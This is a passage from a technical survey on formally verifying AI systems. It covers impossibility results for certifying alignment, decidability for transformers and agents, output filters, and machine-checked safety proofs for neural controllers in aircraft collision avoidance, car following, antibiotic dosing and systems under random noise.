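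An easier method is to run the judge on each output before releasing it, and to replace any output that fails with a fixed acceptable answer. The combined system then passes the judge's check on every input, whatever the network computes, as long as the network and the judge both halt. For example, a network that outputs its confidence that a picture shows a cat might produce a number above 1. A final step that changes numbers below 0 to 0 and numbers above 1 to 1 guarantees that the result is a valid probability.

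Loops can undo this guarantee. A language model produces text until it emits an end marker, which might never happen, so developers impose a length limit. An agent calls the model repeatedly in an outer loop, which may also run forever. A judge that examines one output at a time does not cover the whole sequence. Melo and colleagues propose a step counter that forces the entire agent into a final state, and also suggest a utility function that subtracts a growing penalty for running time. The utility function gives less assurance than the counter, because the agent stops only if it actually maximises that function, which is itself a claim about alignment.

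They also say that guaranteed halting makes the other properties of a system decidable. That is true only if the inputs are bounded too. For example, a program could take an input $n$, simulate a machine for $n$ steps, and give an unacceptable answer if the machine has halted by then and an acceptable one otherwise. This program always halts, but it satisfies the judge on every input exactly when the machine never halts. Halting is also not necessary for a proof, since the water tank controller runs forever and has a two-line proof of safety.

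### Agarwal's trilemma

A procedure that is sound and complete for some class of systems may still take too long to be useful. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) therefore adds a third requirement, *tractability*, which means that the running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the system. Its main claim, a trilemma, is that no procedure for certifying alignment can have all three properties, although any two are possible together. For example, a procedure that certifies everything is complete and tractable, and an exhaustive solver can be sound and complete but may need exponential time.

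Agarwal derives the trilemma from two barriers. The first is the difficulty of deciding whether a system has the property. For Turing-complete systems, Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can do this. For feedforward networks, Agarwal relies on a 2017 result by Guy Katz and colleagues about networks of *ReLU* units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. They proved that it is *NP-complete* to determine whether any input within given linear bounds produces an output within given linear bounds. If the output bounds describe the forbidden outputs, running the network once is enough to check a proposed violating input, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

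The network is hard to check because its $n$ units allow up to $2^n$ combinations of active and inactive units. For any one combination, the network is a linear function and easy to check. A violation again has a short certificate, but there may be no short proof that no violation exists.

Agarwal states the first barrier for any non-trivial alignment property. This is too broad, because Rice's theorem has no counterpart for feedforward networks. For example, "the output on input 0 is positive" is a non-trivial semantic property, and running the network once decides it.

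The second barrier is supposed to hold however much computing power the verifier has. Agarwal illustrates it with systems that have a single parameter $\theta$, take a number $x$ between 0 and 1, and output 1 if $x > \theta$ and 0 otherwise. A system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the range, so $\theta$ must be at most 0.05. The system with $\theta = 0.04$ is aligned and the one with $\theta = 0.06$ is not, but their outputs differ only for inputs between these values. A verifier that tries finitely many inputs, all outside this gap, gets the same outputs from both systems. If the verifier is sound, it must reject both, including the aligned one, so it is incomplete.

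This argument works only if the verifier cannot look inside the system. A verifier that reads $\theta$ and compares it with 0.05 is sound, complete and very fast. Agarwal's definitions give the verifier the whole system as input, and only the proof restricts it to queries. Even a verifier restricted to queries can 
query $x = 0.05$ if it is given the rule, and certify the system if the output is 1. It then wrongly rejects only the system with $\theta$ exactly 0.05. Agarwal also proves that a sound verifier with $n$ queries must reject aligned systems across an interval of width at least $1/(2(n+1))$, but that proof moves the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems to wherever the queries left the widest gap.

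The second barrier limits an outside auditor who can only send inputs to a model and read the answers, but not developers, who have the parameters. Agarwal argues that the barrier would remain even if every NP-complete problem had a fast solution, but in that case a fast procedure could use a ReLU network's parameters to find a violating input whenever one existed. The claim that the trilemma has two independent causes therefore fails for these networks. The trilemma itself still holds for them, because the first barrier is enough to establish it on the usual assumption that NP-complete problems have no fast solution.

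Agarwal's own experiment shows how a verifier can cover infinitely many inputs without querying them. The experiment used a small network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, trained to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1. *Interval bound propagation* starts with a range for each input and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain each unit's value. It certified boxes covering up to 49% of the region, each containing infinitely many points. It was inconclusive for boxes covering 64% or more, and for the whole region it could guarantee only that the output was at least 0.0002.

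Agarwal attributes this failure to the second barrier. A more likely reason is that the method treats the units' ranges as independent, which makes the bounds looser as the box grows. Splitting the region into smaller boxes would tighten the bounds. The network was also right on only 95% of a grid of test points, so it may actually break the rule somewhere in the region, in which case no sound method could certify the whole region.

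### What the human assumes

A different kind of argument compares AI systems with people. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a 2026 conference paper by Panigrahy and Sharan, considers systems that may answer a question or abstain. In the paper, a system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, which corresponds to soundness, and *trusted* by a group of people if everyone in the group assumes it is accurate. It is *human-level* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can be all three.

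The problem they use is whether a given program is *well-behaved*, meaning that it halts on every input. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, an earlier version of the paper, sketch the simplest case, in which the AI system $A$ is deterministic and always halts. Write a program $G$ that does the following:

1. It runs $A$ on $G$'s own code.
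2. If $A$ outputs "well-behaved", $G$ loops forever.
3. Otherwise, $G$ returns 0 and stops.

If $A$ outputs "well-behaved", $G$ loops and $A$ is wrong. An accurate $A$ therefore never gives this output, and $G$ returns 0. Anyone who assumes that $A$ is accurate can thus conclude that $G$ is well-behaved, although $A$ cannot output this conclusion.

The full proof also covers systems that sometimes run forever or behave randomly. In this version, $G$ receives a program $P$ and a supposed record of $A$ examining $P$. Instead of running $A$, it checks that the record is valid, which always takes finite time. If the record ends with "well-behaved", $G$ runs $P$ on the same input and returns the result with "Not" in front. If an accurate $A$ could certify $G$, one could give $G$ its own code and the record of that certification, and its output would have to equal itself with "Not" in front.

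This $G$ resembles the program $q$ that a sound rulebook cannot certify. The human's advantage is again an assumption, that $A$ is accurate, and $A$ cannot use it to certify $G$. $A$ could safely output "if I am accurate, $G$ is well-behaved", but the task allows only "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" and "don't know".

The result therefore does not depend on any special human ability. A second AI system that assumed the accuracy of the first could also certify $G$. The human's proof depends on the same assumption. If $A$ is inaccurate and certifies $G$, then $G$ loops forever, and the person who trusted $A$ has proved a falsehood. Panigrahy and Sharan say that they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior, and they distinguish their result from the argument of the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that people can see truths no machine can.

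Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to any property covered by Rice's theorem, including "never enters a harmful state", provided that $A$ always halts and that running $A$ does not itself give a program the property. A similar limit holds when some error is allowed. They call a system *calibrated* if, for each program, it either always abstains or outputs "halts" with a probability within 0.25 of the program's actual probability of halting. For every calibrated system that always halts, they construct a program that halts with probability at least 0.99 but on which the system always abstains. The program runs the system on itself repeatedly to estimate whether it outputs "halts" more than half the time, then runs forever if it does and halts if it does not.

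This is a modest loss for certification, because an accurate verifier remains accurate when it abstains on $G$, and a developer who needs a certified program can write one that does not run the verifier on its own code.

### Are language models covered?

Rice's theorem applies to classes of systems that can carry out any computation. Whether language models form such a class depends on what counts as part of the model. A language model is usually a *transformer*, a neural network that takes a sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and outputs probabilities for the next one. Software then chooses a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. The network can take in only a fixed number of tokens at once, its *context window*, and it calculates with numbers of fixed precision.

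Many papers claim that transformers are *Turing-complete*, which means that for every computable function there is a single transformer that computes it on inputs of any length. *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) examines the assumptions behind these claims. In most of the proofs, the context window grows with the length of the input or of the computation, and the precision usually grows too or has no limit. Such proofs describe a series of ever larger transformers, each of which handles inputs up to a certain length. Agarwal bases the undecidability claim on papers of this kind, such as those by Merrill and Sabharwal and by Li and Wang, but acknowledges that deployed models with fixed windows and finite precision fall outside Rice's theorem.

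A fixed network has finitely many possible inputs. With 100,000 different tokens and a window of 1,000, there are $10^{5000}$ ways to fill the window, and a program could in principle run the network on each. Such a network is also provably limited. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that no single finite-precision transformer can do arithmetic correctly on expressions of every length, even if it writes out its intermediate steps. One reason is that the numbers encoding each token's position eventually repeat.

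Deployed systems still accept long texts, because software decides what to put into the window when it is full. Cui and colleagues show that the power of the whole system depends heavily on this software. The last column of the table follows from their results by standard arguments:

| What the software does | Power of the system | Can a procedure decide "never does X"? |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces earlier text with a short summary | At most that of a machine with a fixed amount of memory | Yes, even for all inputs of any length |
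| Reads the front of a queue, deletes its first token and adds the new token at the end | That of a machine whose memory is proportional to its input | Yes for any one input, no for all inputs together |
| Lets the model read and write unlimited external memory | That of a Turing machine | No, even for one input |

The second row shows that undecidability can arise without Turing-completeness. Consider a system of this kind whose input is supposed to be a complete record of a particular machine's run. The system checks that each step follows from the one before, and misbehaves if the record is valid and ends with the machine halting. On any one input it has only finitely many configurations, so we can work out what it does on that input. But an input that makes it misbehave exists exactly when the machine halts, so no procedure can decide for all such systems whether they are safe on every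 input.

Qiao and colleagues prove full Turing-completeness for an agent consisting of two finite-precision transformers, an unlimited memory and four simple tools. Each cycle of the agent carries out one step of a Turing machine. They construct the transformers' parameters separately for each machine, so the theorem does not show what a particular trained model does. Cui and colleagues point out a simpler argument that is enough in practice, which is that a system that can run Python programs is Turing-complete whatever its language model is like, if one ignores the computer's memory limit. With that limit, the system is finite, although Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that a claim about all finite hardware configurations at once is also undecidable.

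### Certificates for language models

A decidable question can still take too much computation to answer. Transformers contain feedforward layers, so verifying them in general is at least as hard in the worst case as verifying ReLU networks. Agarwal considers sound and complete solvers practical for moderately sized components, such as embedded controllers, but regards how much a sound and fast verifier could establish about current language models as an open question.

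The published safety claims that Agarwal examined are all measurements. OpenAI, for example, reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. That figure came from internal test prompts and does not bound what the model does with other prompts.

Some guarantees are still easy to obtain by controlling the output. If a filter removes every answer that contains a string from a fixed list, a short proof can show that no released answer contains a listed string, however large the model is. The proof covers only what the filter checks. Melo and colleagues compare their judge to *Constitutional Classifiers*, filters that detect and block potentially harmful text. These filters are themselves trained models, so a proof could show that every released answer passed the classifier, but not that the answer was harmless.

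### "We need only certify the system we build"

The usual reply to the impossibility results is that a theorem about all programs leaves open whether any particular one can be certified. A stronger reply uses the filter that Melo and colleagues describe, which replaces any output that fails a computable judge. If a system's outputs always pass the judge, the filter never replaces one, so the filtered system behaves exactly like the original but takes longer. It also has a short proof of safety, which the original may lack. So if alignment means only that every output passes the judge, developers can insist on a certificate without giving up any aligned behaviour, as long as they implement that behaviour in a form that has a proof.

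The reply is weaker if the system must also answer every request. The filter cannot make a silent system respond, so each system then needs a proof that it halts. For any sound checker, some behaviour of this kind has no certified program. To find one, list all the certified programs and write a new program that answers every request, but whose answer to the $n$-th request is acceptable and differs from the $n$-th listed program's. This requires only that the judge accept at least two answers to each request. Developers can avoid the problem by setting a deadline, but this excludes answers that would take longer.

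The best argument on the other side is that many of the harms people want the judge to exclude depend on what happens after an output leaves the system, for example when someone runs a program that the agent wrote. A judge that has to predict the effects of arbitrary programs has the same problem as the gatekeeper, so it must refuse some harmless ones. The more an agent's work depends on running whatever code a task requires, the more these refusals limit its usefulness. Training adds a practical difficulty, because it selects parameters for performance and does not supply the kind of invariant that the designer of a tank controller can provide.

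Neither difficulty rules out certifying a particular system. Both are smallest when the system has few inputs, runs no code of its own and must avoid an event with an exact definition, such as a collision between two aircraft.

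## A neural network that steers aircraft apart, proved safe for unlimited time

An aircraft collision avoidance system takes in a handful of numbers and picks one of a few fixed instructions. ACAS X, a family of such systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration is developing, looks up its instructions in a large table of scores. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) explain that certified aircraft hardware has little memory for such a table and that neural networks can approximate it in far less space. In VerticalCAS, their simplified open-source version, replacing the table with networks cut storage from 1.22 GB to 103 KB, and the networks gave the correct instruction 94.9% of the time. That accuracy figure doesn't show whether any of the incorrect instructions could cause a collision.

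VerticalCAS advises a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft, the intruder, comes close. Its state consists of the difference in height, the two vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. It can issue nine advisories, such as "clear of conflict", "do not climb" and "strengthen climb to at least 2,500 feet per minute". It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and 100 feet apart vertically.

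### Following encounters for a fixed time

Julian and Kochenderfer used *reachability analysis*, which calculates forward from a set of starting states. A network verifier first bounds the advisories the network can give anywhere in the set. The analysis then works out where the aircraft could be one second later, given those advisories and any acceleration within fixed limits, and repeats this for each following second. Where the exact set of states is too complicated, the analysis uses a larger, simpler one.

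If the enlarged sets contain no near collision, the real system has none either, provided that the aircraft keep to the assumed limits. The method is therefore sound, but it is incomplete because an enlarged set may contain a near collision that no real encounter leads to. Julian and Kochenderfer used it to prove that networks for vertical and for horizontal manoeuvres were safe, and they could also allow for pilot delay and sensor error.

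Each repetition enlarges the sets a little, so they tend to grow until they include a bad state. If a new set fitted inside the earlier ones, the sets together would form an inductive invariant, which would prove safety for unlimited time. The growth usually prevents this, so most such tools guarantee safety only up to a fixed horizon. This matters little for VerticalCAS, where the countdown starts at 40 seconds at most, but it is a serious limitation for a car following another for hours.

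### An envelope of safe actions

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) describes VerSAILLE, a method that starts from a *control envelope* instead of following encounters forward in time. A control envelope is a rule that gives, for each state, a set of actions proved safe in that state. The paper's running example is a car following another on a straight road, and the aircraft proof has the same structure.

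Let $p$ be the gap between the cars, $u$ the speed at which the gap is closing, and $B$ the strongest braking. The rear car uses up a distance of $u^2/(2B)$ before it matches the speed of the front car, so it can avoid a crash as long as $2Bp > u^2$. For example, with braking of 5 m/s² and a closing speed of 20 m/s, the gap must be more than 40 metres. Suppose that the controller makes a decision at least every $T = 0.1$ seconds. The envelope then permits these actions:

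- Full braking is always permitted.
- Holding the speed is permitted only if the condition will still be true after $T$ seconds, which means that $2B(p - uT) > u^2$. At a gap of 50 metres this is fine, because the gap will still be 48 metres. At 41 metres it is forbidden, because the gap would shrink to 39.
- Any other acceleration is permitted under a similar but longer condition.

The envelope determines which actions are permitted, but not which of them to take. A car that always braked would be safe but useless, and a network can learn to choose permitted actions that improve comfort or save energy. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) points out that a proof about an envelope covers infinitely many possible controllers but does not yet verify any particular one.

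The proof that the envelope is safe uses *differential dynamic logic*, which Platzer developed for systems that combine computed decisions with continuous motion. Programs in this logic can contain assignments, tests, free choices, loops and differential equations. The formula $[\alpha]\psi$ means that $\psi$ is true after every possible run of the program $\alpha$. The claim about the car has the form

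$$\varphi \rightarrow [(\mathrm{ctrl};\ \mathrm{plant})^*]\,\psi,$$

where $\varphi$ describes the starting states, ctrl is the envelope, plant is the motion of the cars for up to $T$ seconds, and $\psi$ is $p > 0$. The star stands for any number of repetitions, which is how unlimited time enters the claim. The motion may end at any moment up to $T$, so the claim also covers the time between decisions.

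The invariant is the condition $2Bp > u^2$. Under full braking, $p$ falls at the rate $u$ and $u$ falls at the rate $B$, so $2Bp - u^2$ changes at the rate $-2Bu + 2uB = 0$. If it starts positive, it stays positive. This argument doesn't require a formula for the car's position, so it also works for differential equations whose solutions can't be written down. The envelope permits other actions only when they preserve the condition. The condition implies $p > 0$ because $u^2$ is never negative.

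Teuber and colleagues print the invariant with "≥" instead of ">". This is probably a slip, because a car that started exactly on the boundary and braked fully would end up with a gap of zero.

### From one decision to unlimited time

A tool named ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that is true of a state and an action only if the envelope permits that action in that state. If $g(s)$ is the network's output in state $s$, the specification for the network is

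$$\forall s\;\; \bigl(\mathrm{Invariant}(s) \rightarrow \mathrm{Permitted}(s, g(s))\bigr).$$

This formula concerns a single decision and contains no differential equations.

It is nevertheless enough for unlimited time. If the invariant is true when the network makes a decision, then by the specification, the envelope permits the network's action. The proof about the envelope shows that every permitted action avoids a crash until the next decision and leaves the invariant true at that point. By induction, the same holds for every later decision. Nobody has to analyse two decisions in a row, so no errors build up. The network's choices in states where the invariant is false don't matter, because the system never reaches those states.

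### Checking the network in every state

The remaining task is to search for a state in which the invariant is true but the network's action is not permitted. Existing network verifiers could not do this, because they accept only linear conditions in a fixed format and the specification contains terms such as $u^2$. Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote Mosaic, a procedure that breaks the question into pieces that those verifiers accept:

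1. It adds linear bounds on either side of every nonlinear condition.
2. It divides the inputs into regions that do not overlap, each with its own linear question.
3. It gives each question to an existing verifier, which lists all the regions where the network might violate the specification. Within each listed region the network is a linear function, because no ReLU unit switches between active and inactive.
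4. It checks each listed region against the original nonlinear conditions with an exact solver, and discards the region if only the bounds were violated.

The exact solver's problem never has more unknowns than the network has inputs, however many units the network contains. Teuber and colleagues prove that Mosaic is sound and complete, so within the given ranges of inputs it reports a violation exactly when there is one. Dividing the inputs first also avoids much repeated work. In one aircraft scenario, simple rewriting could have produced 39 trillion linear questions, while Mosaic produced 19,000.

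### What the check found

For the aircraft, Teuber and colleagues took the envelope and invariant from Jeannin and colleagues, who had proved them in differential dynamic logic. Jeannin and colleagues had also shown that the original ACAS X proposal was unsafe. The controller has a separate network for each previous advisory, each with six hidden layers of 45 ReLU units. The check covered intruders in level flight, height differences of up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds of up to 100 feet per second and countdowns from 6 to 40 seconds.

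| Previous advisory | Result | Regions with violations | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | none | 0.35 hours |
| Do not descend | Safe | none | 0.28 hours |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 hours |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 hours |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 hours |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 hours |
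| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 hours |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 hours |

The result for "do not climb" depended on Mosaic's exact solver, because the linear bounds alone had produced false alarms.

A violation means that the network gives a forbidden advisory in some state inside the invariant. That state may never occur in practice, like level 12 in the water tank, so a violation does not by itself prove that a collision will happen. But for each of the six unsafe networks, Teuber and colleagues show an encounter in which the advice leads to a near collision. In one, the pilot is already climbing on the system's advice when the network switches to advising a descent, and the near collision follows six seconds later. These findings do not contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's earlier proof, which concerned smaller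 networks with five layers of 25 units.

The two "safe" results do not prove that the whole controller is safe. The "do not climb" network may correctly advise a descent at 1,500 feet per minute, but the network for that advisory then makes the next decision, and it failed the check. The induction works only if every network that can take over meets the specification. The two results show only that no advisory from these two networks leads to a collision by itself. They also exclude "clear of conflict" advisories, and a partial check with climbing or descending intruders found violations even for these two networks.

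The proof for cruise control was closer to complete. A network with four layers of 64 units chose unsafe accelerations for about 3% of its inputs, and some of these choices led to crashes in simulation. Teuber and colleagues trained it further on situations from the regions where it had made unsafe choices. A 124-second check then proved the retrained network safe for unlimited time, except at gaps below 0.08 on a scale that went up to 100. For those gaps, they suggest emergency braking as a backup. The proof also does not cover a trip once the gap has exceeded 100, because they restricted the claim to the range of values used in training.

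For comparison, they ran four fixed-horizon tools on the original network, with only 0.009% of these states to cover. NNV took 711 seconds to prove that the car would not crash within 0.1 seconds. The other three reached no result.

Another of their experiments shows how much ordinary testing can miss. They trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind, and it flew 30,000 test steps without a crash. Mosaic still found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. Only certain sequences of gusts were dangerous, and the random wind almost never produced them.

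### What completeness covers

Mosaic can be complete because Alfred Tarski proved that a procedure can determine whether any statement is true if it combines real numbers, addition, multiplication and comparison with logical words such as "and", "not", "for all" and "there is". No procedure can do this for the same statements about whole numbers. Real numbers differ because no formula in Tarski's language is true of exactly the whole numbers, so the language cannot describe computations of unlimited length.

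A ReLU network and the specification can both be written in this language, so an algorithm can decide whether the network meets the specification. Nobody knows of such an algorithm for networks with sigmoid units, which involve the exponential function.

The general decision procedure is very slow because its running time is doubly exponential in the number of variables. For a network with $N$ units and $I$ inputs and a specification with $M$ conditions, Teuber and colleagues put the worst-case running time at $O(2^{M+2^{N+I}})$ for encoding the whole network and $O(2^{M+N+2^I})$ for Mosaic. Mosaic's bound is much lower for the aircraft networks, which have 270 units but only a few inputs.

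VerSAILLE as a whole is incomplete. It can reject a safe network because the envelope is stricter than necessary, or because the network breaks the rules only in states that never occur. It also needs an invariant to start from. The reachable states of a safe system always form one, but there may be no formula for them. For example, a counter that starts at 0 and keeps adding 1 reaches exactly the whole numbers from 0 upwards, and no formula in Tarski's language describes this set. The larger set $x \ge 0$ is enough to prove that the counter never becomes negative.

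Some safe systems have no suitable larger set either. This is true of some loops whose steps consist of polynomials and case distinctions. Tarski's procedure can decide whether such a loop stays safe for $n$ rounds, so "it is always safe" is a Pi-1 statement. But no procedure can decide this statement for all such loops, because they can simulate any program by storing its memory in the digits of a real number. Some safe loops therefore have no invariant in Tarski's language. Otherwise, we could decide the statement for every loop by alternating between searching for an invariant, which Tarski's procedure can check, and searching for a violation.

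A richer language can describe the reachable states of every such loop, but no procedure can decide all the statements in it. In 1978 Stephen Cook separated this problem from the question of whether the proof rules for programs are good enough. He assumed that the language used for the conditions can express the necessary invariants, and that an *oracle*, a hypothetical device, correctly answers every question in that language. Under these assumptions, the rules he studied prove every true claim of the form "if the program stops, its result is correct". Such rules are called *relatively complete*.

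Platzer proved in 2008 that differential dynamic logic is complete relative to an oracle for questions about differential equations. Given such an oracle, its rules for loops, choices and tests are enough to prove every valid formula in the logic. No such oracle exists, so people still have to find invariants and prove facts about the motion, as Jeannin and colleagues did for the aircraft.

### A dosing controller that relies on an unchecked axiom

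The aircraft proof has two halves, one about the envelope and one about the network. KeYmaera X, the *proof assistant* for differential dynamic logic, can verify the first half. A proof assistant is a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks them. Network verifiers prove the second half. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, point out that only a pen-and-paper argument joins the two halves, so no machine has checked that they combine into a valid proof.

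*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) brings both halves into the proof assistant Rocq, for a network that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. Too much vancomycin in the blood can damage the kidneys. The network sets a dose every 12 hours based on the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The claim is that the concentration never exceeds a limit $C_{safe}$, however many doses the patient receives.

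The proof again relies on a property of a single decision. In the model, each dose raises the concentration to a peak, after which its effect declines. If $c$ is the concentration at the time of the decision and $f(c)$ is the dose, the network must satisfy

$$c + \mathrm{peak}(f(c)) \le C_{safe} \quad \text{for all } c \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } C_{safe}.$$

Doses are far enough apart that each one peaks before the next, so the amount left from earlier doses can only fall while a new dose takes effect, and the total stays within the limit until the next decision. Sirman and colleagues proved this induction in Rocq. The peak is proportional to the dose, so the property is linear and the network verifier Marabou can check it. They wrote the property once in Vehicle, a specification language for neural networks, which translated it for both Marabou and Rocq.

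However, Rocq does not check Marabou's result. The property enters the Rocq proof as an *axiom*, a statement that the proof assistant accepts without proof. If Marabou has a bug or Vehicle translates the property incorrectly, Rocq may accept a proof whose conclusion is false for the actual network. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge both risks.

Sirman and colleagues also had trouble translating the property for Marabou. To prove a "≤" property, Marabou has to search for an input that gives ">", but it does not support strict inequalities, so Vehicle replaced ">" with "≥". They call this unsound, but as they describe it, the change errs on the side of caution, because loosening the search condition can only add counterexamples. The main problem is that the property then fails at the limit itself, where even a dose of zero gives a total of $C_{safe}$.

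The solution was to split the property in two. Up to 99% of the limit, the total must stay strictly below the limit. Above 99%, the dose must be smaller than a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, and the proof treats any such dose as zero. It therefore assumes that the equipment gives no drug when the network requests less than $\varepsilon$.

Removing the axiom would not fix an omission in the main theorem. As printed, the theorem's total counts only the doses that the controller gives and leaves out any drug already in the blood at the start, although the theorem allows a starting concentration of up to $C_{safe}$. This looks easy to repair, because the initial amount only declines. Rocq would not catch such an omission, because it checks whether a theorem follows from its assumptions, not whether it is the theorem a doctor would want. The theorem also sets no lower limit on treatment, so a network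 that gave almost no drug would satisfy it. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients.

### Replacing the axiom with a certificate

To connect the two halves, Daggitt and colleagues, who include Teuber, extended Vehicle to export specifications to the proof assistants Rocq, Isabelle/HOL, Agda and Imandra. The verifier and the proof assistant then use the same specification, which removes the pen-and-paper step. They used Rocq to prove that a medical device with a neural controller stays safe for unlimited time in a model with continuous dynamics. They believe this is the first such proof in a general-purpose proof assistant. But anyone who relies on an axiom from Vehicle must still trust the network verifier.

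A verifier could remove the need for this trust by supplying a certificate with its answer. To show that a ReLU network has no violation, a verifier typically shows that various sets of linear inequalities have no solution, and a list of multipliers can certify this for each set. For example, no numbers satisfy $x + y \le 1$, $-x \le -1$ and $-y \le -1$ together, because multiplying each inequality by 1 and adding them gives $0 \le -1$. Once the solver has found the multipliers, a checker only has to multiply, add and compare.

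*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) develops certificates of this kind with rational multipliers, so the checker can use exact arithmetic and nobody has to trust the solver. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the time to check one certificate grows linearly with the size of the inequalities and multipliers. A complete proof may still be very long, because it may need a separate certificate for each of many combinations of active and inactive units.

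*TorchLean* (2026) describes a framework for neural networks in the proof assistant Lean. In this framework, Lean checks results from outside tools against a formal definition of what the network computes, rather than accepting them as axioms. Sirman and colleagues plan something similar for Vehicle, which would supply full certificates that a proof assistant can check.

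## Learned controllers under random disturbance

The proofs for aircraft, cars and drug doses cover every disturbance within fixed limits, however unlikely. Some controllers can't meet that standard, because a rare series of gusts or sensor errors would make them fail. A proof may still show that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is below a certain number. Both kinds of proof can use a function that assigns a number to each state, often a second neural network trained for the purpose.

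### Barrier certificates for systems without noise

A *barrier certificate* is a function $B$ on states that is at most 0 in every state the system can reach and above 0 in every unsafe state. For systems that move in steps, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, use three conditions:

- $B(s) \le 0$ for every starting state $s$.
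- $B(s) > 0$ for every unsafe state $s$.
- $B(s') \le (1-\lambda)\,B(s)$ for every state $s$ and its successor $s'$, where $\lambda$ is a constant above 0 and at most 1.

The last condition implies that if $B(s) \le 0$, then $B(s') \le 0$, so the states with $B \le 0$ form an inductive invariant. For the water tank, $(x-4)^2 - 16$ is at most 0 exactly when the level $x$ is between 0 and 8, which is the invariant found earlier. Soundness depends only on the sign of $B$, so the inequality with $\lambda$ is stricter than necessary, and some functions that describe a good invariant fail it.

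For continuous motion, Abate, Bogomolov and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reach Set Computation via Neural Barrier Certificates*, replace the last condition with one about rates of change. If $f(x)$ is the rate at which the state $x$ changes, then

$$\nabla B(x) \cdot f(x) < 0 \quad \text{wherever } B(x) = 0.$$

The left side is the rate at which $B$ changes as the system moves. A run can't get from $B \le 0$ to $B > 0$ because it would have to cross the boundary $B = 0$, where $B is falling. As with the braking car, nobody has to solve the differential equation.

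In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020) trained a controller and its barrier certificate together. One of their systems is a car that moves at constant speed and has to follow a straight line. Its state consists of its distance from the line and its angle to it. The car starts within 1 unit of the line and must never be more than 5 units away or turn more than 90 degrees from it. The controller had one hidden layer of 5 neurons, and the certificate had one of 10. Zhao and colleagues trained both on a grid of 65,536 states, without simulating any journeys, and then used a solver to check the certificate's conditions.

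### Certificates that fall on average

Suppose a state starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by 0.5 or 1.2 with equal chance. States of 10 and above are unsafe. Thirteen increases in a row take the state to 10.7, so no barrier certificate exists. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at least $1/2^{13}$, or about 0.00012.

To bound this risk from above, we can use a *supermartingale*, a quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value. Zhi and colleagues require a function $B$ with these properties:

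- $B(s) \ge 0$ for every state.
- $B(s) \ge 1$ for every unsafe state.
- From every state that is not unsafe, the expected value of $B$ after one step is at most $B(s)$.

The risk of ever reaching an unsafe state from $s_0$ is then at most $B(s_0)$. To see why, stop each run at its first unsafe state, and let $M_n$ be the value of $B$ after $n$ steps. Until the run stops, $B$ doesn't rise on average, and afterwards it doesn't change, so the expected value of $M_n$ is at most $B(s_0)$. But $M_n$ is at least 1 if the run has reached an unsafe state, and at least 0 otherwise. If $p_n$ is the probability of reaching an unsafe state within $n$ steps, then

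$$p_n \le \mathbb{E}[M_n] \le B(s_0).$$

The right side doesn't depend on $n$, so the bound covers unlimited time. The bound is a case of an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939.

For the example, we can try powers of $x/10$, which all equal 1 at the edge of the unsafe set. A power passes the test if the average of the two factors, raised to that power, is at most 1:

| Certificate | Average factor per step | Bound on the risk from $x = 1$ |
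|---|---|---|
| $x/10$ | 0.85 | 0.1 |
| $(x/10)^2$ | 0.845 | 0.01 |
| $(x/10)^3$ | 0.9265 | 0.001 |
| $(x/10)^4$ | about 1.07 | none |

The fourth power fails because it gives too much weight to the increases. The exponent does not have to be a whole number, though, and 3.56 still works. It gives an upper bound of about 0.00028, so the actual risk is between 0.00012 and 0.00028.

### Noise that continues for ever

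In this example, the state shrinks on average, so most of the risk comes early. Now suppose that any step that would take the state below 1 leaves it at 1 instead. Thirteen increases in a row will then lead from any state to an unsafe one, however long the system has run. Such a series will eventually occur with probability 1, so no certificate can give a useful bound on the risk over unlimited time.

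Zhi and colleagues can still bound the risk over a limited time. They let the expected value of $B$ rise by up to a constant $c$ at each step, so the risk within $T$ steps is at most $B(s_0) + cT$. In the modified example, the expected value of the cube rises most from $x = 1$, which gives $c = 0.000364$. The risk within 1,000 steps is then at most 0.365. After about 2,700 steps the bound reaches 1 and is no longer useful.

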